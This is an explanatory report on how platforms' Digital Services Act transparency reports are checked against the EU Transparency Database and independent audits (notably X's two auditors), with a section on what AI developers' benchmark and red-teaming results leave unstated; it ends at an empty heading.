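# Checking self-reported data against independent records: from platform transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act to AI developers' evaluation results

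## What platforms and AI developers report about themselves

Self-reported data are figures that an organisation publishes about its own conduct or products. Large online platforms publish figures on the posts, videos and accounts they restrict, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish figures on how their models perform in tests. In both cases the company also holds the data behind the figures. If a platform reports that it removed two million posts for bullying, or a developer reports that its model answered 90 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly, readers cannot recount the posts or re-mark the answers from the published figure alone.

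European Union law provides part of a remedy for platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires platforms to publish totals on their content moderation and to file a record of each decision behind those totals. It also gives regulators and some researchers a way to access the largest platforms' internal data.

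### The three sources under the Digital Services Act

The totals appear in transparency reports. Article 15 requires providers of intermediary services, meaning firms that carry, store or spread other people's information, to publish a report at least once a year, though most micro and small firms are exempt. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reports include orders from national authorities, the number of items taken down, and the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Article 24 adds out-of-court disputes and the suspension of users who misuse the service. Under Article 42, very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months. The very large platforms must also describe their moderation staff and the languages those staff understand.

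Services explain individual moderation decisions in statements of reasons. Under Article 17, a service that removes or otherwise restricts a user's content because it considers the content illegal or against its terms must tell the user what it did and why. Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send these statements to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*, which opened in September 2023. According to its home page, 367 active platforms submitted about 3.8 billion statements over six months, and 43 per cent of the decisions were fully automated.

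Anyone can download the statements, but they don't include the moderated content, and platforms must remove personal data before filing them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the database. The Commission offers the daily files for 18 months, then moves them to internal storage and leaves only aggregate statistics on a public dashboard. Transparency reports must stay public for five years, so a researcher who wants to recount an old report from individual statements needs to have saved them within those 18 months.

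Article 40 allows the Commission, the national regulators known as Digital Services Coordinators, and "vetted researchers" to obtain the company's own data. Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for researchers. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU establishment examines the application and, if satisfied, sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and the means of access. The platform may transfer the data directly, or the researchers may have to work inside a secure computing environment. A platform can ask for changes to the request, but commercial considerations do not automatically entitle it to refuse.

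That regulation's examples of data that researchers may request include archives of moderated content, which the public Transparency Database lacks. If the data are also available elsewhere, applicants may justify their request with evidence that the other source is unreliable, so a researcher who has found faults in the Transparency Database can cite them as grounds for access. However, research under Article 40 must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, so wanting to check a reported number is not enough by itself.

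### One removed post

A hypothetical case shows how these records connect. On 3 September 2025, a user in Portugal posts a comment mocking a classmate on a very large platform. The platform's software flags the comment the next day, and a moderator removes it for breaking the bullying clause in the platform's terms and conditions. No authority has ordered the removal, and no user has complained.

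The platform sends the user a statement of reasons and files a version without personal data in the Transparency Database. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical documentation for these submissions, sets out the fields. The platform fills in most of the fields that affect counts by choosing from a fixed list, but it describes the facts of the case in its own words. After 31 December, the platform totals its figures for the half-year and counts the comment once in each of several cells of the transparency report. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the layout of that report, and its instructions use removal for bullying as an example.

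| Detail of the decision | Entry in the statement of reasons | Place in the half-yearly report |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content | Column for removals |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions | Sheet for own-initiative measures under the terms and conditions |
| Subject | Cyber violence, with the optional keyword "cyber bullying and intimidation" | Row for cyber violence, and the row for bullying beneath it |
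| What prompted it | Own voluntary initiative | Same sheet; removals after formal notices go elsewhere |
| Dates | Posted 3 September, restricted from 4 September | Period from 1 July to 31 December |
| Role of software | Detection automated, decision not automated | Possibly the column for solely automated means |
| Platform's reference | A unique identifier | None |

To check the total, a researcher counts all the platform's statements that have the same ground, category and source and whose restriction began in the half-year, then compares the count with the figure in the report. The daily files group statements by the day of submission, so a removal on 30 December may be in a January file, and a researcher who stops at the December files will miss it.

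The table entry is "possibly" because the template is ambiguous. The column heading refers to measures taken after *detection* with solely automated means, but the instruction for that column refers to measures *taken* solely using automated means. Software found the Portuguese comment and a person removed it, so a platform would include the removal if it followed the heading but not if it followed the instruction. The source of a decision can also be classified differently in the report and the database. In the report, "own initiative" covers any measure that did not follow an authority's order or a notice under Article 16, the DSA's formal channel for reporting illegal content. The database also has the option "other type of notification". If a user had reported the comment through some other channel, the removal could count as own initiative in the report and as another type of notification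 in the database without anyone having made an error.

Only the platform can use the unique identifier to find the comment in its own systems. Outsiders can count the removal, but they cannot read the comment to judge whether it was bullying.

### What the common templates changed

Until 2025 this kind of recount was laborious. Platforms chose their own formats and categories, and the reporting periods of very large platforms depended on when the Commission had designated them. Many platforms published their figures in PDFs or on web pages, with numbers inside charts, so researchers had to extract the data and then guess which category in the report matched which in the database.

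The implementing regulation fixed the half-year periods (January to June and July to December), gave platforms two months after each period to publish, and required files in CSV, a plain table format that software can read directly. It also imposed a single list of categories. If several categories fit an item, the platform must choose the one that best covers the grounds of the decision and count the item once. The sub-category figures must add up to the figure for the category above them, so an outsider can make a simple check of the arithmetic before opening the database.

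These rules applied to data from 1 July 2025, and the Commission changed the database to match on the same day. For example, "pornography or sexualized content" is no longer a main category. The current lists include "adult sexual material" as a keyword, and the report template places it under other violations of the terms and conditions. A data series that spans July 2025 may therefore jump because the labels changed. The first reports in the common format came out by the end of February 2026, and a second round followed in August.

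Platforms may also correct a report after publication, provided they mark the new version, explain the changes and keep the old version public. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, published its report for the second half of 2025 on 27 February 2026 and replaced it on 1 April with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). Anyone who compares such a report with the database needs to note which version they used.

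### A consistency check is not an independent check

The Commission runs the Transparency Database, but platforms supply the data in it. Comparing a platform's reports with the database is therefore a consistency check, which tests whether two records from the same company agree. An independent check compares the company's claim with data that someone else gathered or drew from the company's systems.

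A platform's report can match the database and still be wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, but a fault in its logging software means that it records only 900. It then files 900 statements and reports 900 removals. A mismatch, in turn, does not by itself show which record is at fault. Suppose the platform logs and reports all 1,000 removals correctly but sends the statements in batches of 100, and the database rejects one whole batch because it contains an invalid entry. If the platform never corrects and resends that batch, the database will hold only 900 statements, even though the report's figure of 1,000 is right.

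Amaury Trujillo and two colleagues first checked platforms' transparency reports against the DSA database by hand, in work initially released as *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023). Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) introduced a systematic procedure in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*. They state that it tests internal coherence, not accuracy, because platforms supply both records. The European Commission made the categories in the two records match, which it presented in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) as a way to enable "consistency checks across the two DSA transparency tools at scale". In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) then compared the first harmonised reports of eight social media platforms with the database and found that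 substantial mismatches persisted.

Tessa and colleagues proposed an independent check based on Article 40. The checker would obtain the content that a platform moderated in a given period, sort it by type of violation with the help of AI tools, and use the metadata to rebuild the statement of reasons that each decision should have produced. Comparing these with the statements the platform actually filed would reveal missing or misdescribed decisions. This test is stronger but still imperfect, because the platform supplies the data and could leave out the same decisions again, and the AI tools will misclassify some posts. It also depends on access that researchers have found hard to get.

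### What an AI evaluation result leaves open

AI developers face a similar problem of trust with their evaluation results. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers run many evaluations and publish a selection in a system card, a document released with a new model to describe its evaluations and safeguards.

Many of the results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain 500 faults in real software, with automatic tests that check whether each repair works. To run it, the developer needs a harness, which is software that gives the model the tasks and tools such as a command line, and collects its answers. The developer also chooses which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to test. Training produces many checkpoints, and the developer may not release the one it tested.

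Safety results often come from red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully or break its safeguards. The result may be a description of what the attackers achieved or a rate, such as the share of attacks that succeeded. The rate depends heavily on how skilled the attackers were, how long they had, whether they could adjust their approach after a refusal, and what they counted as success.

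Even a benchmark score, which looks more like an ordinary measurement, needs a good deal of interpretation. Take an invented line from a system card:

*Model A: 72% on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks.*

A model that solves 360 out of 500 tasks scores 72 per cent. If 20 tasks failed to run because of a software fault and the developer dropped them, the same 360 successes would give 75 per cent, so a reader needs to know the denominator. The number of attempts allowed per task can change the score much more. A model that solves a particular task half of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent, of solving it at least once in three independent attempts. A developer that counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds will report a higher figure than one that allows a single attempt, with the same model and tasks.

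"Model A" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a checkpoint from weeks before release or a version without the safeguards customers will get. Many models can use more or less computation before they answer, and the developer decides how much to allow. The harness matters because a model that can run its own code and read the error messages may be able to fix its mistakes. The scoring rule may rely on automatic tests, human judges or another AI model, and these can disagree about the same answer. Some of the tasks and their solutions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case the score partly measures recall.

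Even when the developer discloses all of this, chance still affects the score. If the 500 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score, is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500), or about two percentage points. A competitor that scores 74 per cent might therefore be no better. A developer may well give many of these details elsewhere in the system card, and a bare percentage in a summary is not a sign of bad faith. But when summaries give only a percentage, two honest testers could publish different figures for what looks like the same test.

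For an AI developer, the closest equivalent of a DSA transparency report is the system card, since both give results that the company compiled for publication. The equivalent of a statement of reasons would be a record of one attempt at one task, with the prompt, the model's answer, the settings and the score. The equivalent of Article 40 access would be a right for regulators or outside researchers to examine those records inside the company, or to test the checkpoint that the developer tested. The parallel is imperfect, and in one respect AI results are easier to check. No outsider can repeat the moderator's decision to remove the Portuguese comment, but anyone with access to a model can run the same benchmark tasks again and get a score without relying on the developer's records.

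## Comparing a platform's reports with its own decision records

A recount can start from one decision, such as the removal of the Portuguese comment, or from a published total. Tessa and colleagues start from the total and work back to the statements of reasons that should account for it.

### From a published total to its statements

The checker first extracts every total from the transparency report. For reports that predate the common CSV format, Tessa and colleagues suggested parsing web pages and using text-recognition software for tables and charts in PDFs. They also suggested large language models, which are good at extracting data from PDFs.

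Suppose one of the totals is 50,000 comments removed for hate speech between January and June. The checker selects the platform's statements in the database that match that period, content type and violation, then adds them up the way the report did. If the sum is 46,000, the checker flags the gap of 4,000 for investigation and moves on to the next total. A platform could run this check on a draft report before publishing it, and a regulator or auditor could run it afterwards.

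Selecting the right statements is harder than adding them up, because platforms often fill in the relevant fields vaguely. In late 2025, according to Trujillo and colleagues, Pinterest gave "other" as the content type of every statement and labelled 99.7 per cent of them "Pin", which can mean an image, a video or something else. Facebook and Instagram also used "other" for more than three quarters of their statements, because moderators had acted against an account and the database had no content type for accounts.

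The violation field had similar problems in the database's early months. On five of the eight largest social media platforms, the most common category was "scope of platform service", which covered age limits, language requirements, disallowed goods and nudity. A platform could therefore reasonably file the removal of a nude photograph under either this category or pornography. YouTube attached a keyword, intended to give more detail, to about 83 per cent of its statements, but the keyword was always "other". YouTube explained that it had not finished mapping its own categories to the database's.

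A narrow total, such as the number of hate-speech comments, is therefore often impossible to recount. Most published comparisons use broad totals or the share of decisions with a given feature.

### The first hundred days of the database

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci) analysed all 353.12 million statements that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube submitted between 25 September 2023 and 2 January 2024, and compared them with each platform's latest transparency report.

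The reports and the database mostly covered different dates. The Facebook and Instagram reports ended on 30 September, five days after the database opened. TikTok's covered only September, and X (2023) reported on the period from 28 August to 20 October. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci could rarely compare counts for the same days, so they mostly compared proportions, especially the share of decisions that involved software. Such a comparison is fair only if a platform moderated in much the same way before and after the database opened.

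Even with that allowance, some differences were large. TikTok reported removing 45 per cent of violating content (excluding ads) automatically, while the share in its statements was 95 per cent. LinkedIn's figures were closer, at 99 per cent in the report and 85 per cent in the database.

Meta reported that automated systems removed 94 per cent of the content it took down on Facebook and 98 per cent on Instagram. Yet none of the statements it filed described a decision as fully automated, and nearly all described the decision as partially automated. The two records agree only if the reader ignores the distinction between "fully" and "partially". Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci suspected that Meta chose "partially" because its staff check the accuracy of the automated systems. They disagreed with this use of the label because no person takes part in the individual decision.

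X had the most inconsistencies. It reported about 2.05 million moderation actions over 54 days, or some 38,000 a day. Over the database's first 100 days it filed 466,400 statements, fewer than 4,700 a day. The descriptions did not match either:

| | X's transparency report | X's statements of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Use of software | 36.5% of actions on content, 74.3% of actions on accounts | None |
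| What X acted against | About 2 million accounts and 56,000 pieces of content | 99.8% "synthetic media", a label for material such as AI-generated images |
| Main reasons | Accounts: manipulation and spam (95%). Content: violent speech (47%) | Mostly pornography or sexualised content |
| Speed | No comparable figure | Every decision on the day the content appeared |

The statements are hard to believe even without comparing them to the report. They imply that X's staff found and judged nearly half a million items by hand and dealt with each one the same day. X also gave illegality as the ground for every statement, while the other seven platforms based almost all of theirs on their terms and conditions. However, X's transparency report was among the most detailed of the eight, so the faults in the database do not show that X kept poor records of its moderation.

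The DSA gives priority to notices of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has appointed for their expertise. Snapchat attributed a few hundred decisions to trusted flaggers before any regulator had appointed one. The company already ran its own programme under the same name, and had apparently entered those notices in the field meant for official trusted flaggers. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci could work this out because Snapchat had described its programme publicly, but they had no similar information to explain most of the other discrepancies.

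### Four reports from Instagram

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) examines one platform's first four transparency reports under the DSA. It checks for internal consistency (whether the figures within a report add up), external consistency (whether the report agrees with other records, such as the database) and historical consistency (whether successive reports are comparable).

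The internal check compared the total for removed content with the categories listed above it. In Instagram's first report, the listed categories add up to 4.9 million removals but the total is 76.3 million, so 94 per cent of the removals belong to no listed category. Meta labels the last row "Total (including other violations)", so the total may be correct, but a reader cannot tell what those other violations were. The next report has a new row for spam, with 29.6 million removals, and only 1.4 million removals fall outside the listed categories. This suggests that much of the uncategorised content in the first report was also spam.

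Sekwenz and colleagues consider the unexplained remainder a breach of the rule that a total must equal the sum of its categories, but that rule comes from the common template, which did not apply until July 2025. Their own figures contain a similar small error. They give the remainder in the fourth report as 147,746, but the rows in their table leave 92,702.

For the external check, they compared the number of accounts that Instagram reported closing with the number in the database:

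| Report | Period | Terminations reported | Terminations in the database | Report minus database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 April to 30 September 2023 | 9,506,546 | 109,919 | 9,396,627 |
| 2 | 1 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | 15,360,549 | 9,041,495 | 6,319,054 |
| 3 | 1 April to 30 September 2024 | 17,991,379 | 12,560,641 | 5,430,738 |
| 4 | Probably October to December 2024 | 18,462,723 | 23,721,798 | −5,259,075 |

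The huge gap in the first row comes almost entirely from mismatched dates. Meta's first Facebook report covered 25 April to 30 September (Meta, 2023), and its first Instagram report covered the same 159 days. Instagram filed its first statements on 26 September, so the report and the database overlap by only five days. At the report's average daily rate, Instagram would have closed about 300,000 accounts in those five days, so the true shortfall may be around 190,000. That estimate is uncertain because the daily number varies. Sekwenz and colleagues note in their limitations that the first report predates the database, but their table presents that report's gap in the same way as the others.

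Dates may also explain why the gap changes sign in the last row. Meta's third reporting period ended on 30 September 2024, and the period covered by its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) starts on 1 January 2025. Unless two reports overlap, the fourth covers only October to December 2024. If Sekwenz and colleagues counted six months of statements for it, as they did for the previous two reports, the database figure would be too high for the comparison. The gap could also arise because the database count includes temporary suspensions. Sekwenz and colleagues note that Instagram uses the term "account terminations" in its reports and "account restrictions" in its statements. In the database, account restrictions include both suspension and termination.

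The second and third reports provide better evidence because the database was open throughout the periods they cover, so its late opening cannot explain any gaps. The database holds 41 per cent fewer terminations than Meta reported for the second period and 30 per cent fewer for the third. Different definitions could still explain these differences.

The length of the reporting periods also affects the historical check. Sekwenz and colleagues found that the total number of content removals fell by 51 per cent between the first and second reports, by 67 per cent between the second and third, and by 44 per cent between the third and fourth. They described these as sharp changes that Meta had not explained. But if the fourth report covers only three months, daily removals rose between the third and fourth reports, from about 66,000 to about 73,000. That fits the figures for the first half of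 2025, when Meta reported 14.3 million removals, or about 79,000 a day. The two earlier falls remain when removals are counted per day.

Changes within categories are harder to attribute to differences between reporting periods. Removals of violent and graphic content rose from 10,184 in the first report to 105,287 in the second, perhaps because of the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Between the second and third reports, removals for child nudity and physical abuse rose from 22,582 to 133,229, yet the number removed by software fell by a quarter. Meta might have moved the work to human reviewers or redefined the category, but it doesn't specify which in its reports. By the fourth report, Meta had merged several categories, including drugs and firearms, so nobody can continue the separate series for them.

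### Eight platforms on one template

The common template removed many of these obstacles. Trujillo and colleagues downloaded all 630.27 million statements that the same eight platforms had submitted for the second half of 2025. They could then compare counts, which the 2023 reports had rarely allowed.

Their main comparison concerns measures that platforms took on their own initiative against violations of their terms and conditions. On most platforms these make up the great majority of statements. To express each gap, they used a measure that they call "log-odds", the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two counts:

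*log ratio = ln (count in the report ÷ count in the database)*

For Facebook, the report has 171.81 million measures and the database has 183.87 million, which gives a ratio of 0.934 and a logarithm of −0.07. For YouTube, excluding ads, the report has 29.95 million and the database has 0.17 million, which gives a ratio of 176 and a logarithm of 5.17. Trujillo and colleagues published a logarithm of 5.19, or a ratio of about 179, because they used exact counts instead of these rounded ones.

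The score is zero when the report and the database have equal counts, positive when the report has more, and negative when the database has more. Because the score is a logarithm, a report with twice as many measures as the database scores +0.69 and one with half as many scores −0.69. As percentage differences, these would be +100% and −50%.

| Platform | Database (millions) | Report (millions) | Report minus database (millions) | Log ratio |
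|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | −12.06 | −0.07 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | +2.83 | +0.05 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | +3.86 | +3.30 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | +15.77 | +0.09 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | +19.10 | +3.36 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | +89.51 | +0.43 |
| X | None | 20.87 | +20.87 | Undefined |
| YouTube | 0.17 | 29.95 | +29.78 | +5.19 |
| YouTube ads | 48.98 | 48.25 | −0.73 | −0.02 |

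For Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's ads, the numbers of measures in the report and the database agree to within about ten per cent. For LinkedIn and Snapchat, the report has nearly 30 times as many measures as the database. The ratio can't be calculated for X because it filed no statements of this kind.

Because the log ratio measures relative size, it can be misleading about the number of decisions involved. TikTok scores only 0.43, but its report has 89.5 million more measures than the database, the largest difference of any platform. YouTube reported 84 actions that followed notices from trusted flaggers, and the database has one. That scores 4.43, which is higher than the score for LinkedIn's gap of nearly four million. The ratio is needed to check whether a platform's reporting system works, and the difference is needed to find how many users' cases are missing from the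 public record.

#### Labels, timing and spam

If a platform labels the same decisions differently in its two records, the counts for a category will differ even though no decisions are missing. Snapchat probably did this to some extent. It filed about 1.76 million statements for decisions that followed formal Article 16 notices, but its transparency report includes only 2,961 such actions. It may have labeled decisions that followed ordinary user complaints as responses to formal notices in the database and as actions on its own initiative in the report.

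The way statements were labelled cannot explain the largest gaps, however. Even if all 2.45 million of Snapchat's statements concerned own-initiative measures, its report would still count eight times as many such measures. Of YouTube's 51.88 million statements, 48.98 million concerned own-initiative measures against ads. The other 2.9 million are about a tenth of the 29.95 million other measures in its report. LinkedIn filed 180,000 statements but reported 4.01 million measures, about 22 times as many.

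Timing matters more at TikTok. The DSA requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay", but TikTok submitted none on 36 days of the half-year, and its median delay between decision and submission was 17.6 days. That delay might push about a tenth of the half-year's statements into January, too late for the data that Trujillo and colleagues collected. Late statements from June would partly offset this. TikTok's gap is 35 per cent of its reported total, so timing probably explains only part of it.

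The law also allows some difference between the two sources. Article 17 does not require a statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly commercial spam, but a platform may still count its removal as moderation in the transparency report. A platform that removes a lot of spam could therefore report many more decisions than it submits to the database and still comply fully. Testing this explanation would require a breakdown of the missing decisions, which the database cannot provide because it does not contain them.

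#### X two years later

X's statements had changed little since 2023, and it still filed them only for illegal content. It filed about 220,000, nearly all for "synthetic media", and in practically all of them it reported that people made the decision without software on the day the content appeared. In its transparency report, X reported 20.87 million own-initiative measures under its terms and conditions and wrote that it takes none on grounds of illegality. If both records are right about the grounds, X left its largest category of moderation out of the database entirely.

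It was also the slowest to file, with no submissions on 52 days and a median delay of 30.9 days. Its transparency report was again much more complete than its statements, and Trujillo and colleagues suggest that separate teams may prepare the two.

### When the counts agree but the descriptions do not

YouTube's ads show the limits of comparing totals. The report has 48.25 million own-initiative measures against ads and the database has 48.98 million, a difference of 1.5 per cent. These totals are among the closest in the study, but the two records give very different shares of automated decisions.

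To measure that difference, Trujillo and colleagues used Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions:

*h = | 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂ |*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of automated decisions in the two records. The measure runs from zero, when the shares are equal, to π (about 3.14), when one share is zero and the other is 100 per cent. With millions of records, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so a significance test would not have helped. For YouTube's ads, *h* is 1.5. Shares of 95 and 31 per cent, for example, would give that value.

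YouTube reported much more automation than its statements indicate, and there were earlier signs of the problem. On 5 October 2023, the company applied 732,400 of the restrictions it later filed, compared with a daily median of 112,800. Almost all of them disabled ads, and YouTube marked the decisions as not automated. *The DSA Transparency Database* points out that people could not plausibly have made so many decisions in one day.

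The result also depends on what the checker counts as automated. The report template refers to solely automated means, while the database marks each decision as fully, partially or not automated. Trujillo and colleagues counted both fully and partially automated decisions as automated. This can only raise the share of automated decisions in the database, so it cannot have caused the shortfall at YouTube. It does, however, shrink the gap at Facebook, which also reported extensive automation but filed many partially automated statements and no fully automated ones. If only fully automated decisions counted, Facebook would have one of the largest gaps.

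A disagreement about definitions may look like a false figure or go unnoticed, depending on how the checker groups the data. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that the Commission define solely, partially and non-automated moderation more precisely. They also want software to check each report against the template before publication. This check would catch faults such as TikTok's use of country codes where the template requires languages, but not a wrong number in the right format.

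### What the comparison cannot settle

Trujillo and colleagues caution that their comparison assumes matching fields in the report and the database describe much the same decisions, and platforms may not have filled them in that way. A gap between the two could come from an error, a different reading of the law, a different time period, a fault in the software that sends the statements, or a different way of counting. For instance, a platform that closes an account with 200 videos might file one statement for the account but report 200 removed videos. The published data are not detailed enough to tell which of these causes explains a gap.

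The comparison also can't establish which record is closer to the truth. X's transparency report looks more reliable, but that judgement rests on how complete and plausible the report is, not on knowledge of what X's moderators did. YouTube's report might overstate the company's measures, or the database might lack nearly all of them.

Trujillo and colleagues were able to check one figure against outside data. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands. Using official statistics, the researchers added the country's 18 million residents, 8.5 million active enterprises and 2 million foreign tourists in an average month to get a deliberately generous maximum of 28.5 million. Because this maximum did not come from the company, they could say that YouTube's figure was the implausible one. Google, which owns YouTube, had itself written that the number should not generally exceed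 the population plus active enterprises. It blamed possible overcounting on the difficulty of following one person across several devices, although the figures were for signed-in users.

Moderation decisions have no such public statistics, and Trujillo and colleagues state that their method cannot detect a decision missing from both records. Detecting one requires evidence from inside the company, which an auditor might examine or researchers might obtain through the Article 40 check that Tessa and colleagues proposed.

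## Checks by auditors and outside researchers

An auditor with access to a platform's systems can look for decisions that are missing from both public records. Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, and they must publish the audit report.

### What an auditor may examine

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. Before an audit starts, the platform must describe its IT systems, its internal controls (the checks it runs on its own compliance) and the benchmarks it uses to judge whether it complies. It must then give the auditor access to all necessary data, including personal data, and to its documents, software, test environments, staff, premises and subcontractors. An auditor could therefore read the Portuguese comment, see who removed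 it, and use the platform's identifier to trace the removal to its statement of reasons and to the half-yearly total, which no user of the Transparency Database can do.

The auditor may use a sample if it chooses the sample without interference and justifies the size and method in its report. A sample is more likely to catch a common fault than a rare one. If a platform filed no statement for 10 per cent of its decisions, a random sample of 50 decisions would have about a 0.5 per cent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of including none of them. If the share were 1 per cent, that chance would be about 60 per cent. The auditor also has to draw the sample from the platform's moderation system, because a sample of filed statements would leave out the decisions that have none.

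Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. They need to be confident that they have not overlooked a misstatement, meaning an omission, misrepresentation or error, whether intentional or not. An auditor can therefore find a figure wrong without deciding whether anyone meant to mislead. Small errors need not change the result, because the auditor sets a materiality threshold beyond which errors would reasonably affect its findings. For published information, it must assess whether any material error or omission might make the information misleading. The regulation's preamble suggests that this can include the accuracy of the data in transparency reports, and that auditors might independently reproduce accuracy indicators for software, such as the error rates that platforms report for automated moderation.

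For each obligation, the auditor gives one of three conclusions:

- *Positive*: the platform complied.
- *Positive with comments*: the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not alter the conclusion.
- *Negative*: the platform did not comply.

An auditor that cannot reach reasonable assurance either way must explain why. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative.

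Audit evidence is independent in that someone outside the company selects and tests it, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor. The DSA limits this conflict of interest by barring auditors whose fee depends on the result, who have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, or who have audited it for more than ten years.

### Results of the first two audit years

*Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), by the accountancy firm KPMG, compares the published audits. The first round of audits, published in 2024, covered 19 services, and the second, published in late 2025, covered 23. KPMG also audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in how well the system appears to work.

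Across all obligations, positive conclusions rose from 72 per cent in the first year to 79 per cent in the second, while positive conclusions with comments fell from 17 to 15 per cent and negative ones from 11 to 6 per cent. But the share of services with a negative overall opinion only fell from 84 per cent to 83 per cent (19 of 23), because one failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative. In the second year, the pornography site Stripchat received a positive overall opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

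Part of the improvement in the separate conclusions may come from how they are counted. The three percentages add up to 100, so they leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose that auditors reach 100 conclusions, of which 72 are positive, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. The next year, they decline to conclude on five of the 11 obligations that failed, and nothing else changes. Of the remaining 95 conclusions, 76 per cent are positive and 6 per cent negative, although no platform has improved. This happened to some extent with X, whose second auditor declined to conclude on several obligations that the first had marked as failures.

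The unit of counting also affects the results. Wikipedia's share of negative conclusions went from zero in the first year to the highest of any service in the second. Its second-year audit contained one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation in that article, so one failure could count several times.

Platforms did worse on transparency reporting than on the law as a whole:

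| Obligation | Negative, first year | Negative, second year | Positive without comments, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on content moderation (Article 15(1)) | 31% | 22% | 43% |
| Figures on disputes and suspensions (Article 24(1)) | 36% | 24% | 57% |
| Filing statements of reasons in the database (Article 24(5)) | 26% | 14% | 68% |
| Details of moderators and accuracy by language (Article 42(2)) | 31% | 14% | 43% |

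Many of the failures concerned missing content, such as categories or breakdowns that the law requires. Others concerned the accuracy of the numbers. Auditors found that some platforms monitored only part of the process that sends statements to the Transparency Database, which led to duplicate and missing statements. For outside researchers, a faulty transfer is only one possible explanation for a gap between a report and the database. These auditors could confirm that such faults occur, but this does not establish how much of any platform's gap they explain.

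Auditors also found transparency reports that did not match the company's internal source data, and totals whose calculation nobody had documented or verified. In some cases they commented on a mismatch but did not count it as a failure, so a platform can pass the audit of its transparency report even if the auditor finds discrepancies in the figures.

### X under two auditors

The consultancy FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, gave X a negative overall opinion in *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, which covered 24 August 2023 to 23 August 2024. X's transparency report failed because it lacked detail on the reasons for users' complaints and the accuracy of automated moderation, and omitted the number and outcomes of out-of-court disputes. A technical fault had also removed five months of user figures from the November 2023 report, which X later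 corrected.

Any careful reader of the reports could have noticed most of those omissions. FTI's inside access mattered more for its other findings. For example, X appeared to enforce its rules differently for "verified" accounts and those with large followings. FTI also found that X had not assessed the risks of its recommender systems rigorously enough, and judged X's measures against systemic risks ineffective.

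FTI wrote that it had gathered less evidence in some areas because X regarded the information as commercially or legally privileged. FTI could not determine whether X handled notices of illegal content diligently and not arbitrarily, so it gave no conclusion on that obligation.

Albert writes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. The company cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired the accountancy firm BDO for the second audit. Of the 19 services with two published audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditor.

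BDO, in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, covered the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. The two firms reached quite different results:

| Obligation | FTI | BDO |
|---|---|---|
| Report on content moderation, Article 15(1) | Negative | Positive |
| Figures on disputes and suspensions, Article 24(1) | Negative | Positive |
| Filing statements of reasons, Article 24(5) | Positive | Positive |
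| Protection of minors, Article 28(1) | Negative | Positive |
| Manipulative design, Article 25(1) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Factors in the risk assessment, Article 34(2) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Measures against systemic risks, Article 35(1) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Contents of the advertising archive, Article 39(2) | Positive | No conclusion |
| Researchers' access to public data, Article 40(12) | Positive | No conclusion |

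BDO reached no conclusion on ten obligations, all under investigation by the European Commission. Another 14 had not been triggered during the period, so BDO assessed only whether X had suitable procedures. Its conclusions on the remaining 51 were positive or positive with comments. BDO nevertheless gave a negative overall opinion, which it attributed to the ten obligations on which it had reached no conclusion. Under the Commission's rules, an overall negative opinion requires at least one negative conclusion, and BDO had none. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same situation and gave no overall opinion.

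Albert argues that X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to withhold judgement. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it. The DSA does not require a platform to keep its auditor, and some other EU auditing rules require companies to change theirs periodically to protect independence.

#### How the auditors tested X's figures

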